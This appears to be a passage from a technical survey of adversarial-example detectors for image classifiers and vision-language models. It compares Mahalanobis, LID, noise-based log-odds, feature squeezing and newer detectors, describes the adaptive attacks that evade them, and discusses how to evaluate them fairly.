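| Attack | Density | LID | Mahalanobis | Density, trained on fast gradient sign | LID, trained on fast gradient sign | Mahalanobis, trained on fast gradient sign |
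|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 81.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% | – | – | – |
| Basic iterative | 82.3% | 96.3% | 99.6% | 16.2% | 95.4% | 98.9% |
| DeepFool | 81.1% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 76.8% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 55.9% | 82.2% | 95.8% | 56.3% | 77.5% | 93.9% |

Across two networks, three datasets and four attacks, the Mahalanobis detector beat LID in 23 of 24 comparisons when both were trained on the attack used in testing. When both were trained on the fast gradient sign method, it beat LID on all the other attacks. Kernel density beat the Mahalanobis detector once, on DeepFool images from SVHN, by 84.3% to 72.2%.

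Training on a single simple attack lowered the detector's score by only two points on Carlini-Wagner images but by more than 13 on DeepFool images. The detector also did worse on the DenseNet than on the ResNet. Its AUC on the DenseNet was 87.3% for Carlini-Wagner and 83.4% for DeepFool, even when it was trained on the attack being tested. On ImageNet, Lee and colleagues tested only the fast gradient sign and basic iterative methods, which were the easiest to detect on CIFAR-10.

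The introduction to their paper describes the 95.8% as the share of Carlini-Wagner images caught when 95% of clean images pass, but the results section and its table give it as an AUC, which is probably correct. A detector with an AUC of 95.8% can have a much lower detection rate at that threshold.

Comparing these numbers with those from another paper is also unsafe. On CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues found that LID detected the Carlini-Wagner attack much better than it detected the fast gradient sign method. Lee and colleagues used the published LID code but found the fast gradient sign method easier to detect. The classifiers and attack settings differed between the two papers, and that was evidently enough to change which attack was harder to detect.

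### When the attacker also lowers the distance

An attacker who knows the class means and the covariance can add the distance to the attack's loss. Lee and colleagues tested this with what they call garbage images, made by minimizing the distance to a chosen class, at the last hidden layer or at every block, without requiring the image to resemble a photograph. The images looked like random noise, and the classifier gave them the chosen label. The detector still separated them from clean images better than LID and the other scores did, and the pixel step helped a lot.

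They took this as evidence that the detector is robust, but it is weak evidence about adversarial images, because noise does not resemble clean images at any layer. An attacker who starts from a photograph already has activations that look normal for one class, and only needs to change them until they look normal for another class.

Later tests started from ordinary images. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) took adversarial images that the detector had caught and attacked them again, this time also trying to evade the detector. On a 110-layer ResNet, 25.7% of them got past the detector and still fooled the classifier, compared with 16.5% for the detector the paper proposes. With a regularised version of the network, the rates fell to 12.9% and 6.8%.

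*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports that a small penalty on the distance cut the detection rate from 100% to 0% on CIFAR-10, while the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. A detector fitted on separate data failed in the same way, so the attacker needed to know only that the defender measures distances in feature space. However, the changes to the images were large. Their $L_2$ distortion was about 12, which on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 is like changing every value by a fifth of its range. An attacker limited to invisible changes may not do as well.

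Researchers still use the Mahalanobis detector as a baseline, for example in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026). *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compared it on medical scans with a detector that adds random noise and checks how the prediction changes. The Mahalanobis detector was less accurate on all three models and raised more false alarms. The comparison was uneven for one model, a vision transformer, because the Mahalanobis detector used only one of its layers to save computation.

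### Watching the logits shift

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) introduced the best-known detector based on noise in *The Odds are Odd*. They expected adversarial changes to be tuned so closely to one image that random noise would partly undo them and move the logits back towards the true class. On clean images, they expected noise to make the classifier slightly less certain without favouring any particular class.

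Let $y$ be the predicted class and $j$ any other class. The detector adds noise $\eta$ to the image many times and averages the change in the difference between the two logits:

$$g_j(x) = E_\eta\big[Z(x+\eta)_j - Z(x+\eta)_y\big] - \big[Z(x)_j - Z(x)_y\big]$$

Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so a shift from dog to cat may be ordinary while an equal shift from dog to truck is not. The detector therefore standardises each shift, using the mean $\mu_{y,j}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{y,j}$ of that shift on clean training images of class $y$:

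$$\bar g_j(x) = \frac{g_j(x)-\mu_{y,j}}{\sigma_{y,j}}$$

It rejects the image if $\bar g_j$ reaches the threshold for that pair for any class $j$.

Suppose the classifier gives an image a logit of 8 for dog and 5 for cat, so the difference (cat minus dog) is −3. Over the noisy copies, the logits average 6 and 5.5, a difference of −0.5, so the shift towards cat is 2.5. If clean dog images shift towards cat by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the standardised shift is (2.5 − 0.5)/0.4 = 5. With a threshold of 3, the detector rejects the image and suggests "cat" as the true label.

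Roth and colleagues found some support for their explanation on CIFAR-10. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, an adversarial image was about 13 times closer to its original than to any other image in the dataset. As they added small to moderate noise to an adversarial image, the true class's probability rose faster than that of the most probable other class, but it never became the highest. Noise alone therefore couldn't restore the correct label, but it caused a measurable drift toward it.

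They also checked whether the detector merely picks up images close to a decision boundary. It doesn't seem to, at least for projected gradient descent, because the images that attack produced were on average farther from the nearest boundary than clean ones, at an $L_2$ distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27.

### Detection rates, and the first adaptive test

The attacks changed each pixel by at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet, except for the two $L_2$ attacks.

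| Classifier | Attack | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | Projected gradient descent | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 7-layer network | Projected gradient descent | 95.0% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 4-layer network | Projected gradient descent | 93.8% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 7-layer network | Projected gradient descent, $L_2$ | 96.1% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 7-layer network | Carlini-Wagner, $L_2$ | 91.6% | 4.8% |
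| ImageNet, five networks | Projected gradient descent | 99.6% to 99.9% | 0.3% to 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | Adaptive | 71.4% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 7-layer network | Adaptive | 75.5% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 4-layer network | Adaptive | 81.3% | 4.1% |

Roth and colleagues set the test's thresholds on adversarial images as well as clean ones, although they describe the test as agnostic about the attack. The test also needs thousands of classifier runs per image, because they draw 256 noisy copies for each combination of noise type and strength and take a majority vote over the combinations. Using only the best combination cuts the time about tenfold, with no large loss in performance.

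A second stage uses the shifts to predict the true label. With this stage, the wide ResNet classified 96.0% of clean images and 92.7% of attacked images correctly, compared with 87.3% and 55.2% for an adversarially trained version of the same network.

For the adaptive test, they borrowed the method that Carlini and Wagner used against dropout. The attack averages its loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, drawn from the same noise as the detector uses, so that the image is still misclassified when noise is added. They also tried following gradients through the detector itself, which worked less well. The detector still caught 71.4% of the images on the wide ResNet, and they concluded that even an attacker who knows about the defence can't evade it.

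### Why surviving the noise wasn't enough

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found the gap by splitting the shift into two parts:

$$g_j(x) = \underbrace{E_\eta\big[Z(x+\eta)_j - Z(x+\eta)_y\big]}_{\text{noisy copies}} + \underbrace{\big[Z(x)_y - Z(x)_j\big]}_{\text{lead on the image itself}}$$

The first part is large when noise shifts the prediction towards class $j$, and the second is large when the classifier is very confident about the image before noise is added. A large value of either part can trigger the detector.

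Suppose the predicted class leads by 8 on a clean image and by 7 under noise, a shift of 1. A projected gradient descent attack keeps increasing the wrong class's lead, perhaps to 40. If that lead drops to 30 under noise, the shift is 10 and the detector rejects the image, even though the wrong class still leads by a wide margin. In a minimal Carlini-Wagner image, the wrong class has only a tiny lead, and noise shifts the scores back towards the true class.

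Averaging the loss over noisy copies reduces the first part but leaves the second abnormally large. To avoid detection, an adversarial image needs a prediction about as confident and as stable under noise as a clean image's.

### Copying the logits of clean images

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had already built such an attack within months of the detector's release. For each class $t$, they computed the average logits $h_t$ of clean images and the average logits $h'_t$ of the same images under noise. Their logit mimicry attack then minimises

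$$\alpha\,\|Z(x')-h_t\|_2 + (1-\alpha)\,\|Z(x'+\eta)-h'_t\|_2$$

with $\alpha = 0.25$ and pixel changes limited to about 3% of the range. They rebuilt the detector on a ResNet with 56 layers and ran every attack with a chosen target label. All the attacks fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time. The table shows the detection rates on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 5%, with pixel values running from −1 to 1.

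| Standard deviation of the noise | High-confidence attack, $\kappa = 50$ | Same attack, averaged over noisy copies | Logit mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

The last row supports the explanation by confidence. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 and clipping the pixel values to a range of 2 turns about 92% of them fully dark or fully bright at random. Little of the picture survives, so the noisy logits reveal little about whether it was adversarial. The detector still caught 98.6% of the images, most likely because their logits were far too large before the noise was added.

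Detection also depends on the threshold. With noise of 0.1 and the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the attack averaged over noisy copies already cut detection to 3.6%.

Hosseini and colleagues then tried to repair the detector by replacing the thresholds with a small neural network that takes as input the ten logits of the image and the ten average logits of its noisy copies. Against the high-confidence attack, the network beat the original test at every noise level, but against logit mimicry it caught at most 1.6% of images at the same 5% false positive rate. Training it on mimicry images raised detection to 62.7%, but an attack that also targeted the new network reduced it to 1.7%.

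Finally, they alternated for 25 rounds between attacking the network and training it on the resulting images. The final version caught 83.1% of ordinary mimicry images but only 2.9% of images made specifically to evade it, a lower rate than its rejection rate for clean images. They conclude that logits can't be used to detect adversarial images. One dataset, one classifier and one small detector network aren't enough to establish such a broad conclusion, though nothing in their results suggests that more rounds would help.

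Tramèr and colleagues attacked the original code and the wide ResNet for which Roth and colleagues had reported 71.4%, again with a limit of 8/255. They picked one clean image $x_t$ from another class and minimised $\|Z(x')-Z(x_t)\|_2^2$, rather than copying a class average. They ignored the noise at first. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the images with one noise source and 10% with ten. More sources weakened the detector because the defender has to loosen the thresholds to keep the same false positive rate.

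Averaging the logit-matching loss over noisy copies as well reduced detection to 0%. Even without accounting for noise, matching the logits had lowered detection far more than the earlier attack, which accounted for noise but did not match the logits. So most of the 71.4% probably came from images classified with too much confidence.

Tramèr and colleagues expect their attack to fail on adversarially trained classifiers, because these make it hard to give one image the logits of another. They leave it to readers to find out how well the detector works on such a classifier and whether a better attack exists.

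*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* still relies on the idea that it is hard to make an attack that resists noise, and argues that evading its detector is equally hard. But Hosseini and colleagues made adversarial images that resist noise on CIFAR-10 in 50 gradient steps. Medical scans may behave differently, but testing this would require a logit-matching attack averaged over noisy copies.

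## Comparing the detectors on attacks that ignore them

Ma and colleagues reported an AUC of 98.9% for LID on Carlini-Wagner images from CIFAR-10, while Lee and colleagues reported 82.2%. A gap of a few points between detectors from different papers is therefore very weak evidence that one is better. Ranking them requires a test in which only the detector changes.

### Setting up a fair test

The comparison must use the same classifier and the same images for every detector. An attack should count as successful only if the classifier labelled the image correctly before the change and wrongly afterwards. Otherwise, if the classifier is right on 65% of clean images, 35% of attacks would seem to succeed even if the attacker did nothing.

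The detection threshold should be set using both correctly and incorrectly classified clean images, because a detector in use will receive both. Misclassified clean images often have low-confidence predictions, so leaving them out tends to understate the false alarm rate.

The negatives should also include noisy copies of clean images, as in the tests by Feinman et al. and Ma et al., because cameras produce noise in poor light.

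The tester needs three separate sets of images: one to fit the detector, one to choose its settings and threshold, and one to measure the result. Every version of an image belongs in the same set, since an adversarial copy is almost identical to its original. At least one attack should appear only in the last set, and the tester should run each attack at several strengths. Testing on a second dataset guards against results that depend on quirks of the first, such as the blank border of MNIST digits.

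Finally, every detector should run at the same false positive rate, fixed in advance. This rule matters most to anyone who wants to use a detector, and the tests below break it more often than the other rules.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose one image in 1,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 98% of adversarial images and rejects 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 images, 100 are adversarial and 99,900 are clean. The detector raises 98 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are correct.

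In general, if a fraction $b$ of the images is adversarial, and the true and false positive rates are $T$ and $F$, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{bT}{bT + (1-b)F}$$

For half the alarms to be correct in this example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, a fiftieth of the 5% that many papers use. Measuring a rate that low requires many clean images. The whole CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so an estimate of 0.1% would be based on only about ten false positives.

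### Two detectors with the same AUC

An AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that no defender would use. Take two detectors whose scores for clean images are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Detector A gives 80% of adversarial images a score above 1 and scores the other 20% like clean images. Its AUC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. Detector B's scores for adversarial images are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, so an adversarial image scores higher than 90% of clean ones on average, and B's AUC is also 90%.

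At a false positive rate of 1%, where the threshold is 0.99, detector A catches 80.2% of adversarial images and detector B catches 5%. At a false positive rate of 20%, A catches 84% and B catches 100%. Someone who has to keep false alarms rare would want A, even though its AUC is no higher than B's.

Detectors with similar AUCs can also differ widely in how many adversarial images they catch at a given false positive rate. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested several versions of one detector on CIFAR-10. The weakest had an AUC of 94.7% and the strongest 98.7%, but at a false positive rate of 5%, the weakest caught 74.1% of adversarial images and the strongest 92.9%.

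### Eight detectors on four datasets

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) reports the broadest comparison of detectors on the same classifiers and attacks. It tests eight detectors, using one classifier trained for each of MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet. All the attacks were untargeted, and the attacker knew nothing about the detectors. Some attacks used the classifier's gradients, some used only its outputs, and some used a second network to create images that might also fool the classifier. The detection rates cover only images that fooled the classifier.

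Four of the eight are familiar: kernel density with dropout uncertainty, LID, feature squeezing and MagNet. The others are:

- Natural scene statistics, which summarises the local contrasts between pixels in 18 numbers and classifies them with an SVM.
- Deep neural rejection, which trains SVMs on late layers of the network and rejects images they classify with low confidence.
- SFAD, an earlier detector by Aldahdooh and colleagues themselves, which adds uncertainty estimates to a similar design and checks whether its own label agrees with the classifier's.
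- Invariant checking (NIC), which models each layer's clean activations, and how one layer's relate to the next, with SVMs that learn from clean images alone.

The table shows averages over 19 gradient-based attacks on MNIST. The fifth column gives the result of the formula above when one image in 1,000 is adversarial. The last column is for CIFAR-10 images attacked by the fast gradient sign method with a step of 8/255, and the false positive rate is in brackets.

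| Detector | Attack used in training | MNIST, detected | MNIST, false positives | MNIST, alarms that are right | CIFAR-10, detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant checking | None | 99.8% | 10.1% | 1.0% | 43.6% (10.1%) |
| Feature squeezing | None | 94.6% | 5.3% | 1.8% | 29.3% (5.1%) |
| SFAD | None | 90.0% | 10.8% | 0.8% | 67.9% (10.9%) |
| MagNet | None | 78.7% | 0.2% | 28% | 0.7% (0.8%) |
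| Natural scene statistics | Projected gradient descent | 77.2% | 0.0% | – | 87.6% (6.6%) |
| LID | Same as in the test | 76.1% | 1.2% | 5.8% | 53.0% (3.8%) |
| Deep neural rejection | None | 67.2% | 10.0% | 0.7% | 32.1% (10.0%) |
| Density and dropout | Same as in the test | 53.0% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 35.0% (7.3%) |

Ranked by detection, invariant checking wins easily on MNIST. But it rejects one clean digit in ten, fifty times as many as MagNet, and with rare attacks 99% of its alarms would be false. MagNet catches a fifth fewer attacks and its alarms are far more trustworthy. The detectors never ran at the same false positive rate, so the table can't settle which is better. (The 0.0% for natural scene statistics is hard to trust, because the images used to train that detector came from the test set.)

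The ranking on MNIST also does little to predict the ranking on CIFAR-10, where invariant checking misses more than half of the images from the simplest attack. Natural scene statistics does best there. MagNet catches almost nothing when the changes are small, but its detection rate jumps to 100% at a step of 32/255. It was set to reject 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images but rejected only 0.8%, so with a properly set threshold it would probably have caught more of the small changes.

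### Where the benchmark disagrees with the original papers

Kernel density with dropout had an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST in Feinman and colleagues' test, but here it comes last, even though it was trained on the same attack it had to detect. The threshold is part of the reason. On one version of projected gradient descent, the detector caught 0.04% of adversarial digits with a false positive rate of 0.0%. It classified nearly every image as clean, which logistic regression can do when negatives outnumber positives, even if its scores rank the images reasonably well. Across all the datasets, its false positive rate ranged from 0% to 17.09%, depending on the training attack. Measuring detection at a fixed false positive rate would have shown whether the scores themselves were poor.

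The bandwidth may also explain some of kernel density's poor results. The right value depends on the network, so the benchmark may be unfair to this detector. Aldahdooh and colleagues used 0.26 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on SVHN, the values Ma and colleagues had found best for other classifiers. On MNIST they used 1.26, a third of Ma and colleagues' value, and on Tiny-ImageNet they used 0.26 again. They say they tuned the bandwidth, but they also blame it for some of the failures on Tiny-ImageNet.

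LID beat density with dropout on 16 of the 19 MNIST attacks, whereas in Ma and colleagues' tests it won on every attack. The clearest exception is the saliency-map attack, where density with dropout caught 88.6% and LID 84.7%, both with false positive rates of about 0.3%. LID also produced many false alarms on the other three datasets when trained on certain attacks, including projected gradient descent and Carlini-Wagner.

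LID worked well on CIFAR-10 against HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the classifier's outputs, but it detected only around 60% of the attack's images on other datasets. Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the attack ending at the decision boundary. That explanation is doubtful, because DeepFool also ends near the boundary, and LID detected 93.3% of DeepFool's MNIST images with a 0.1% false positive rate.

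They also tried the high-confidence attack that Athalye and colleagues had used to evade LID. On MNIST, LID detected 69.2% of these images when each pixel could change by at most 80/255, and 99.9% when the limit was 128/255. Both limits are far above the 4/255 at which LID had failed on CIFAR-10, so the 99.9% does not refute that earlier result.

Feature squeezing comes closest to its original results. It never trains on attacks, so it has fewer ways to depend on how someone else made them. On MNIST it detected 94.6% of attacks, compared with 98.2% in Xu and colleagues' test. It did worst on DeepFool, detecting 67.0%. On CIFAR-10 it again missed most fast gradient sign images.

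The two detectors that use distances in feature space did worse on images made on another network. On CIFAR-10, LID was no longer effective against the basic iterative method or projected gradient descent, although the second network differed from the first by only one dropout layer. Density with dropout also got worse on these attacks. Aldahdooh and colleagues described PCA whitening and the Mahalanobis detector but tested neither, so how they would rank is unknown.

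### Old scores on vision-language models

Many newer systems use a vision-language model such as CLIP, which turns images and text into points in a shared space. To classify a photograph, the model compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. The older scores can be computed directly from the image's position in this space, and GeoDetect (2026) does this with nearest-neighbour distance, Mahalanobis distance, kernel density and LID.

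Vashagh and Razavi-Far instead compare each image with 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. If $s_i$ is the image's similarity to phrase $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between two phrases with related meanings, one of their measurements is

$$E = \sum_{i<j} A_{ij}(s_i - s_j)^2$$

This measure is large when related phrases get very different responses, as when an image resembles "a dog" but not "a puppy". The detector also measures the spread of responses within each group, a Mahalanobis distance from the responses of clean images, and how much the responses change after a slight shift, blur or change of contrast. A small network trained on clean and adversarial images combines 43 such numbers into a score. Much of the detector therefore applies the Mahalanobis score and feature squeezing to phrases instead of classes.

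Across three datasets, three versions of the model and five attacks, the detector's AUC was between 91.0% and 99.95% when it was trained and tested on the same attack. When it was trained only on projected gradient descent, its AUC on the other four attacks was still between 90.1% and 99.8%, a much smaller drop than for the older trained detectors.

The new detector looks less impressive against a simple baseline, the model's confidence (its highest class probability). Confidence did poorly on Carlini-Wagner images from CIFAR-10, with AUCs of 66% to 73%. But on Tiny-ImageNet it beat the new detector in 6 of 15 combinations of attack and model, in one case by 99.5% to 91.7%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far claim that their detector is more stable than confidence, which is true over all three datasets, but a defender should check confidence first because it needs no extra runs of the model.

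### A threshold that did not travel

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) examines the hidden activations of a larger model that describes images in words. A sparse autoencoder rewrites these activations as a combination of a few features, here 64 out of 32,768. The detector, SAEgis, finds the 256 features that respond more to adversarial images than to clean ones. It then rejects any image that activates more of them than 98% of clean images do, so the intended false positive rate is 2%.

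When the test images came from the same dataset as the training images, a version that combines three layers caught 97.0% of attacks with a precision (the share of alarms that were right) of 97.7%. But half the test images were adversarial. If only one in 1,000 were, the precision would drop to about 4%.

The tests on new datasets are the most useful for setting a threshold. Each had 100 clean and 100 adversarial images, so the number of false alarms can be calculated from the precision and detection rate. With the features and threshold taken from medical images, SAEgis rejected 22 of 100 clean photographs in one test, eleven times the intended rate. A simpler baseline, which compares hidden activations with the averages for clean and adversarial images, rejected all 100 in another. Both detectors caught every attack in those tests, so the detection rate alone would not have revealed the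 false alarms.

New attacks caused the opposite failure. With features from a late layer, SAEgis caught 95% of images from one attack when trained on that attack, but only 35% when trained on an older one. With the same training on the older attack, features from an early layer caught 91%, and features from all three layers together caught 99%. The early layer may respond to fine textures that different attacks share.

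In the same experiments, the autoencoder's reconstruction error, a score similar to the one in MagNet's first detector, was almost the same for clean and adversarial images. The comparison did not include any of the older scores in their original form.

### Two recent detectors for ordinary classifiers

Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas (2025), in *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison*, extend the idea behind feature squeezing. They retrain a copy of the classifier on compressed images, run the original image and a set of noisy copies through both networks, and measure how much the image's distance from each class differs between the two networks. They report detection rates of 97.0% to 100% across seven attacks and three datasets, with no clean images rejected.

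These figures are much weaker evidence than they look. The threshold was set above the scores of all the clean test images used to measure false alarms, which guaranteed that there would be none. Every attacked image was also counted as adversarial, although the classifier still labelled 62.7% of the fast gradient sign images from CIFAR-10 correctly.

Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas mix AUCs with detection rates when they compare their method with older detectors. For the Mahalanobis detector, they list 83.4% on DeepFool and 87.3% on Carlini-Wagner, which are the AUCs Lee and colleagues reported on a DenseNet. For feature squeezing, they list 20.8% on the fast gradient sign method and 77.4% on DeepFool, which are Xu and colleagues' detection rates at about 5% false positives. They also credit feature squeezing with 99.6% on fast gradient sign images from ImageNet, where Xu and colleagues reported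 43.4%. The comparison therefore can't support Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas' claim to outperform either detector.

*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) measures instability by making ten altered versions of an image, such as flipped, blurred or partly covered copies, and recording how often the label changes and how far the hidden features move. A separate network, trained on clean images and five kinds of attack, predicts which category an image belongs to. On Tiny-ImageNet, the AUC was 96.1% for the fast gradient sign method and 88.3% for attacks that rotate or warp the image. It was about 84% to 86% for attacks missing from training, including Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool.

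It is unclear what produced these results. Boughdiri and colleagues say that the last stage is trained only on clean images, yet it is supposed to recognise five kinds of attack, and their algorithm never passes it the separate network's prediction. Their comparison with LID and Mahalanobis is a checklist of features and includes no detection rates.

SAEgis, the compression detector and AEGIS have been tested only on static attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested their detector on adaptive attacks, which target the detector itself, and used only these to compare it with LID, kernel density and Mahalanobis distance. None of the four papers shows that a new detector beats the older scores on static attacks under equal conditions.

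### What each detector costs to run

Aldahdooh and colleagues distinguish three kinds of overhead: the time to train the detector, the memory for its extra parameters, and the delay for each image. Training must be repeated whenever the defender adds a new attack to the training data, and the delay determines whether the detector can keep up with a camera.

The delay depends mostly on how many times the detector runs the network. On an Nvidia A100 GPU, Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured 5.9 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image for the confidence baseline and 6.1 for Mahalanobis distance, so computing a distance in feature space adds almost no time once the network has run. Their detector runs the image encoder four times and took 29.3 milliseconds. At 5.9 milliseconds per run, 50 dropout runs one after another would take about 0.3 seconds and 1,000 noisy copies about 6 seconds, though processing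 copies together shortens both.

The next table gives each detector's best and worst results on static attacks. The results come from different classifiers and use different measures, so they show where each detector fails but can't be used to rank the detectors. "FP" means the false positive rate.

| Detector | Artefact | Adversarial training data | Cost per image | Strongest static result | Weakest static result |
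|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA whitening | Variance in rare pixel directions | No | One matrix product, no network run | AUC 100%, fast gradient sign, CIFAR-10 | No visible difference, Carlini-Wagner, CIFAR-10 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Batches differ in distribution | No, in the original test | Similarities between all pairs in two batches | Rejected every batch of 50 fast gradient sign digits | Missed 10,000 Carlini-Wagner images, CIFAR-10 |
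| Kernel density | Few training images nearby | Only for tuning | One run, distances to one class | AUC 98.7%, long iterative attack, CIFAR-10 | Density rose for 80% of Carlini-Wagner images, CIFAR-10 |
| Dropout uncertainty | Unstable predictions | Only for tuning | 30 to 50 runs | 96% caught at under 1% FP, two simple attacks, MNIST | AUC 2.65%, long iterative attack, CIFAR-10, trained on fast gradient sign |
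| LID | Neighbours at similar distances | Yes | One run, distances at every layer | AUC 99.8%, long iterative attack, MNIST | 3% caught at 2% FP, high confidence, CIFAR-10 |
| Feature squeezing | Prediction changes after simplifying | No | Three or four runs | At least 98% caught, targeted Carlini-Wagner, CIFAR-10 | None caught, strong iterative attack, CIFAR-10 |
| MagNet, reconstruction error only | Poor reconstruction | No | One run of each autoencoder | 100% caught at 0.2% FP, fast gradient sign, MNIST | 0.7% caught at 0.8% FP, fast gradient sign, CIFAR-10 |
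| Mahalanobis distance | Far from every class mean | Yes | One run, more with the pixel step | AUC 99.9%, fast gradient sign, CIFAR-10 | AUC 72.2%, DeepFool, SVHN |
| Log-odds under noise | Logits shift under noise | Yes, for thresholds | Thousands of runs | 99.9% caught, projected gradient descent, ImageNet | 55.4% caught at 5% FP, high confidence, weak noise, CIFAR-10 |
| Response profiles | Odd responses to general phrases | Yes | Four encoder runs, 29 ms | AUC 99.95%, Carlini-Wagner, CIFAR-10 | AUC 90.1%, attack that warps the image, unseen in training |
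| SAEgis, three layers | Attack-related features active | Yes, about 100 images | Part of one run, three autoencoders | All 100 caught with no false alarms, older transfer attack | 22% FP instead of 2% on a new dataset |
| Compression pair | Two networks disagree | No | Many copies through two networks | 100% caught, fast gradient sign, CIFAR-10 | 97.0% caught, saliency map, ImageNet subset |
| AEGIS | Labels and features unstable | Yes | 11 runs and a second network | AUC 96.1%, fast gradient sign, Tiny-ImageNet | AUC about 84%, attacks unseen in training |

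Feature squeezing and PCA whitening may be worth combining because they miss different attacks. On colour photographs, feature squeezing catches small targeted changes but misses large, simple ones, while PCA whitening does the reverse and adds almost no computation. If each rejects 5% of clean images and their mistakes are independent, rejecting every image that either one flags means losing 9.75% of clean images. To keep the total at 5%, a defender has to set each detector to reject about 2.5%, and each then catches a smaller share of attacks than its published rate.

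## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows it

The detection rates compared so far come from attackers who ignore the detector. A defender also needs to know how much harder the attack becomes for someone who knows the detector is there. Carlini and Wagner measure this with up to three tests, in order:

1. **Attack the classifier alone** with a strong iterative attack, and stop if the detector misses the images.
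2. **Attack the classifier and the detector together**, with full knowledge of both.
3. **Transfer images from a copy.** Split the training data in half and train the defended system once on each half. Attack one copy with full access, then try the images on the other.

An attacker who has only a copy of the detector knows less than one who has the real detector. So if images transferred from the copy succeed and the joint attack fails, the joint attack was badly built.

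### Two goals in one objective

In the joint attack, the image $x'$ must receive the target label $t$ and pass the detector. Let $m(x')$ be the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of $t$, so the classifier assigns $t$ when $m(x')$ is negative. Let $D(x')$ be the detector's score minus its threshold, so the detector accepts the image when $D(x')$ is negative.

The obvious approach is to minimise the sum $m + D$, but a sum can be low because the image far exceeds one goal while missing the other:

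| Candidate image | $m$ | $D$ | $m + D$ | $\max(m,0) + \max(D,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | 1 | −5 | 1 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |

An attack that minimises the plain sum prefers A, which the detector rejects. If each term stops at zero, the attack prefers B, which meets both goals. A safer objective is therefore

$$\text{minimise}\quad \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\big[\max(m(x'),0) + \lambda\max(D(x'),0)\big]$$

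The two terms also need slopes of similar size. Using the detector's probability causes the same problem as using class probabilities in the ordinary attack. The probability's slope is about 0.000006 at a logit of 12 and 0.25 at a logit of 0, so no single $\lambda$ suits the whole search. If the attack uses the logit itself, the slope is 1 everywhere. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout uncertainty mostly failed because of bad scaling.

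### Detectors that are themselves networks

Carlini and Wagner tried the procedure on three detectors that learn from adversarial images. Grosse and colleagues attack every training image, label the results as an extra class, and train a new classifier on the original and attacked images together. Gong, Wang and Ku keep the original classifier and train a separate network to tell clean images from adversarial ones. Metzen and colleagues also train a separate network, but feed it the activations of the classifier's inner layers.

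The extra class needs no special objective. The defended classifier is an ordinary network, so the attacker runs the standard attack on it with one of the ordinary classes as the target. For a separate detector with logit $Z_D$, Carlini and Wagner construct the extra class themselves. With $Z_F$ for the logits of a classifier with $N$ classes, they define

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & i \le N \\ (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j Z_F(x)_j & i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

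The extra class in $G$ should have the highest score exactly when the detector rejects the image, as in the first attack on dropout. The standard attack can then treat $G$ as a single network.

(The formula works only while the largest ordinary logit is positive. If it is −2 and the detector's logit is 0.5, the extra class gets −3 and loses, although the detector rejects the image. An evaluator should always run the finished images through the real detector.)

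| Detector | Dataset | Static Carlini-Wagner attack | Average $L_2$, undefended | Average $L_2$, joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse) | MNIST | 98.5% caught | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network (Gong) | MNIST | 98% accuracy | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network on inner layers (Metzen) | CIFAR-10 | 81% caught, 28% false positives | 0.169 | 0.227 |

In the static test, the extra class caught 98.5% of the attacks, and the network labelled half of the rest correctly, so fewer than 1% of the images were both undetected and mislabelled. But the direct attack succeeded every time, with only 10% more distortion. The attack on Gong and colleagues' detector also succeeded every time.

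Neither detector was designed for CIFAR-10, where both had to reject 40% of clean images to catch 70% of adversarial ones. The joint attacks needed less than 5% more distortion than attacks on an undefended network. Metzen and colleagues' detector raised the distortion needed by a third, but the distortion was so small to begin with that the images still looked unchanged.

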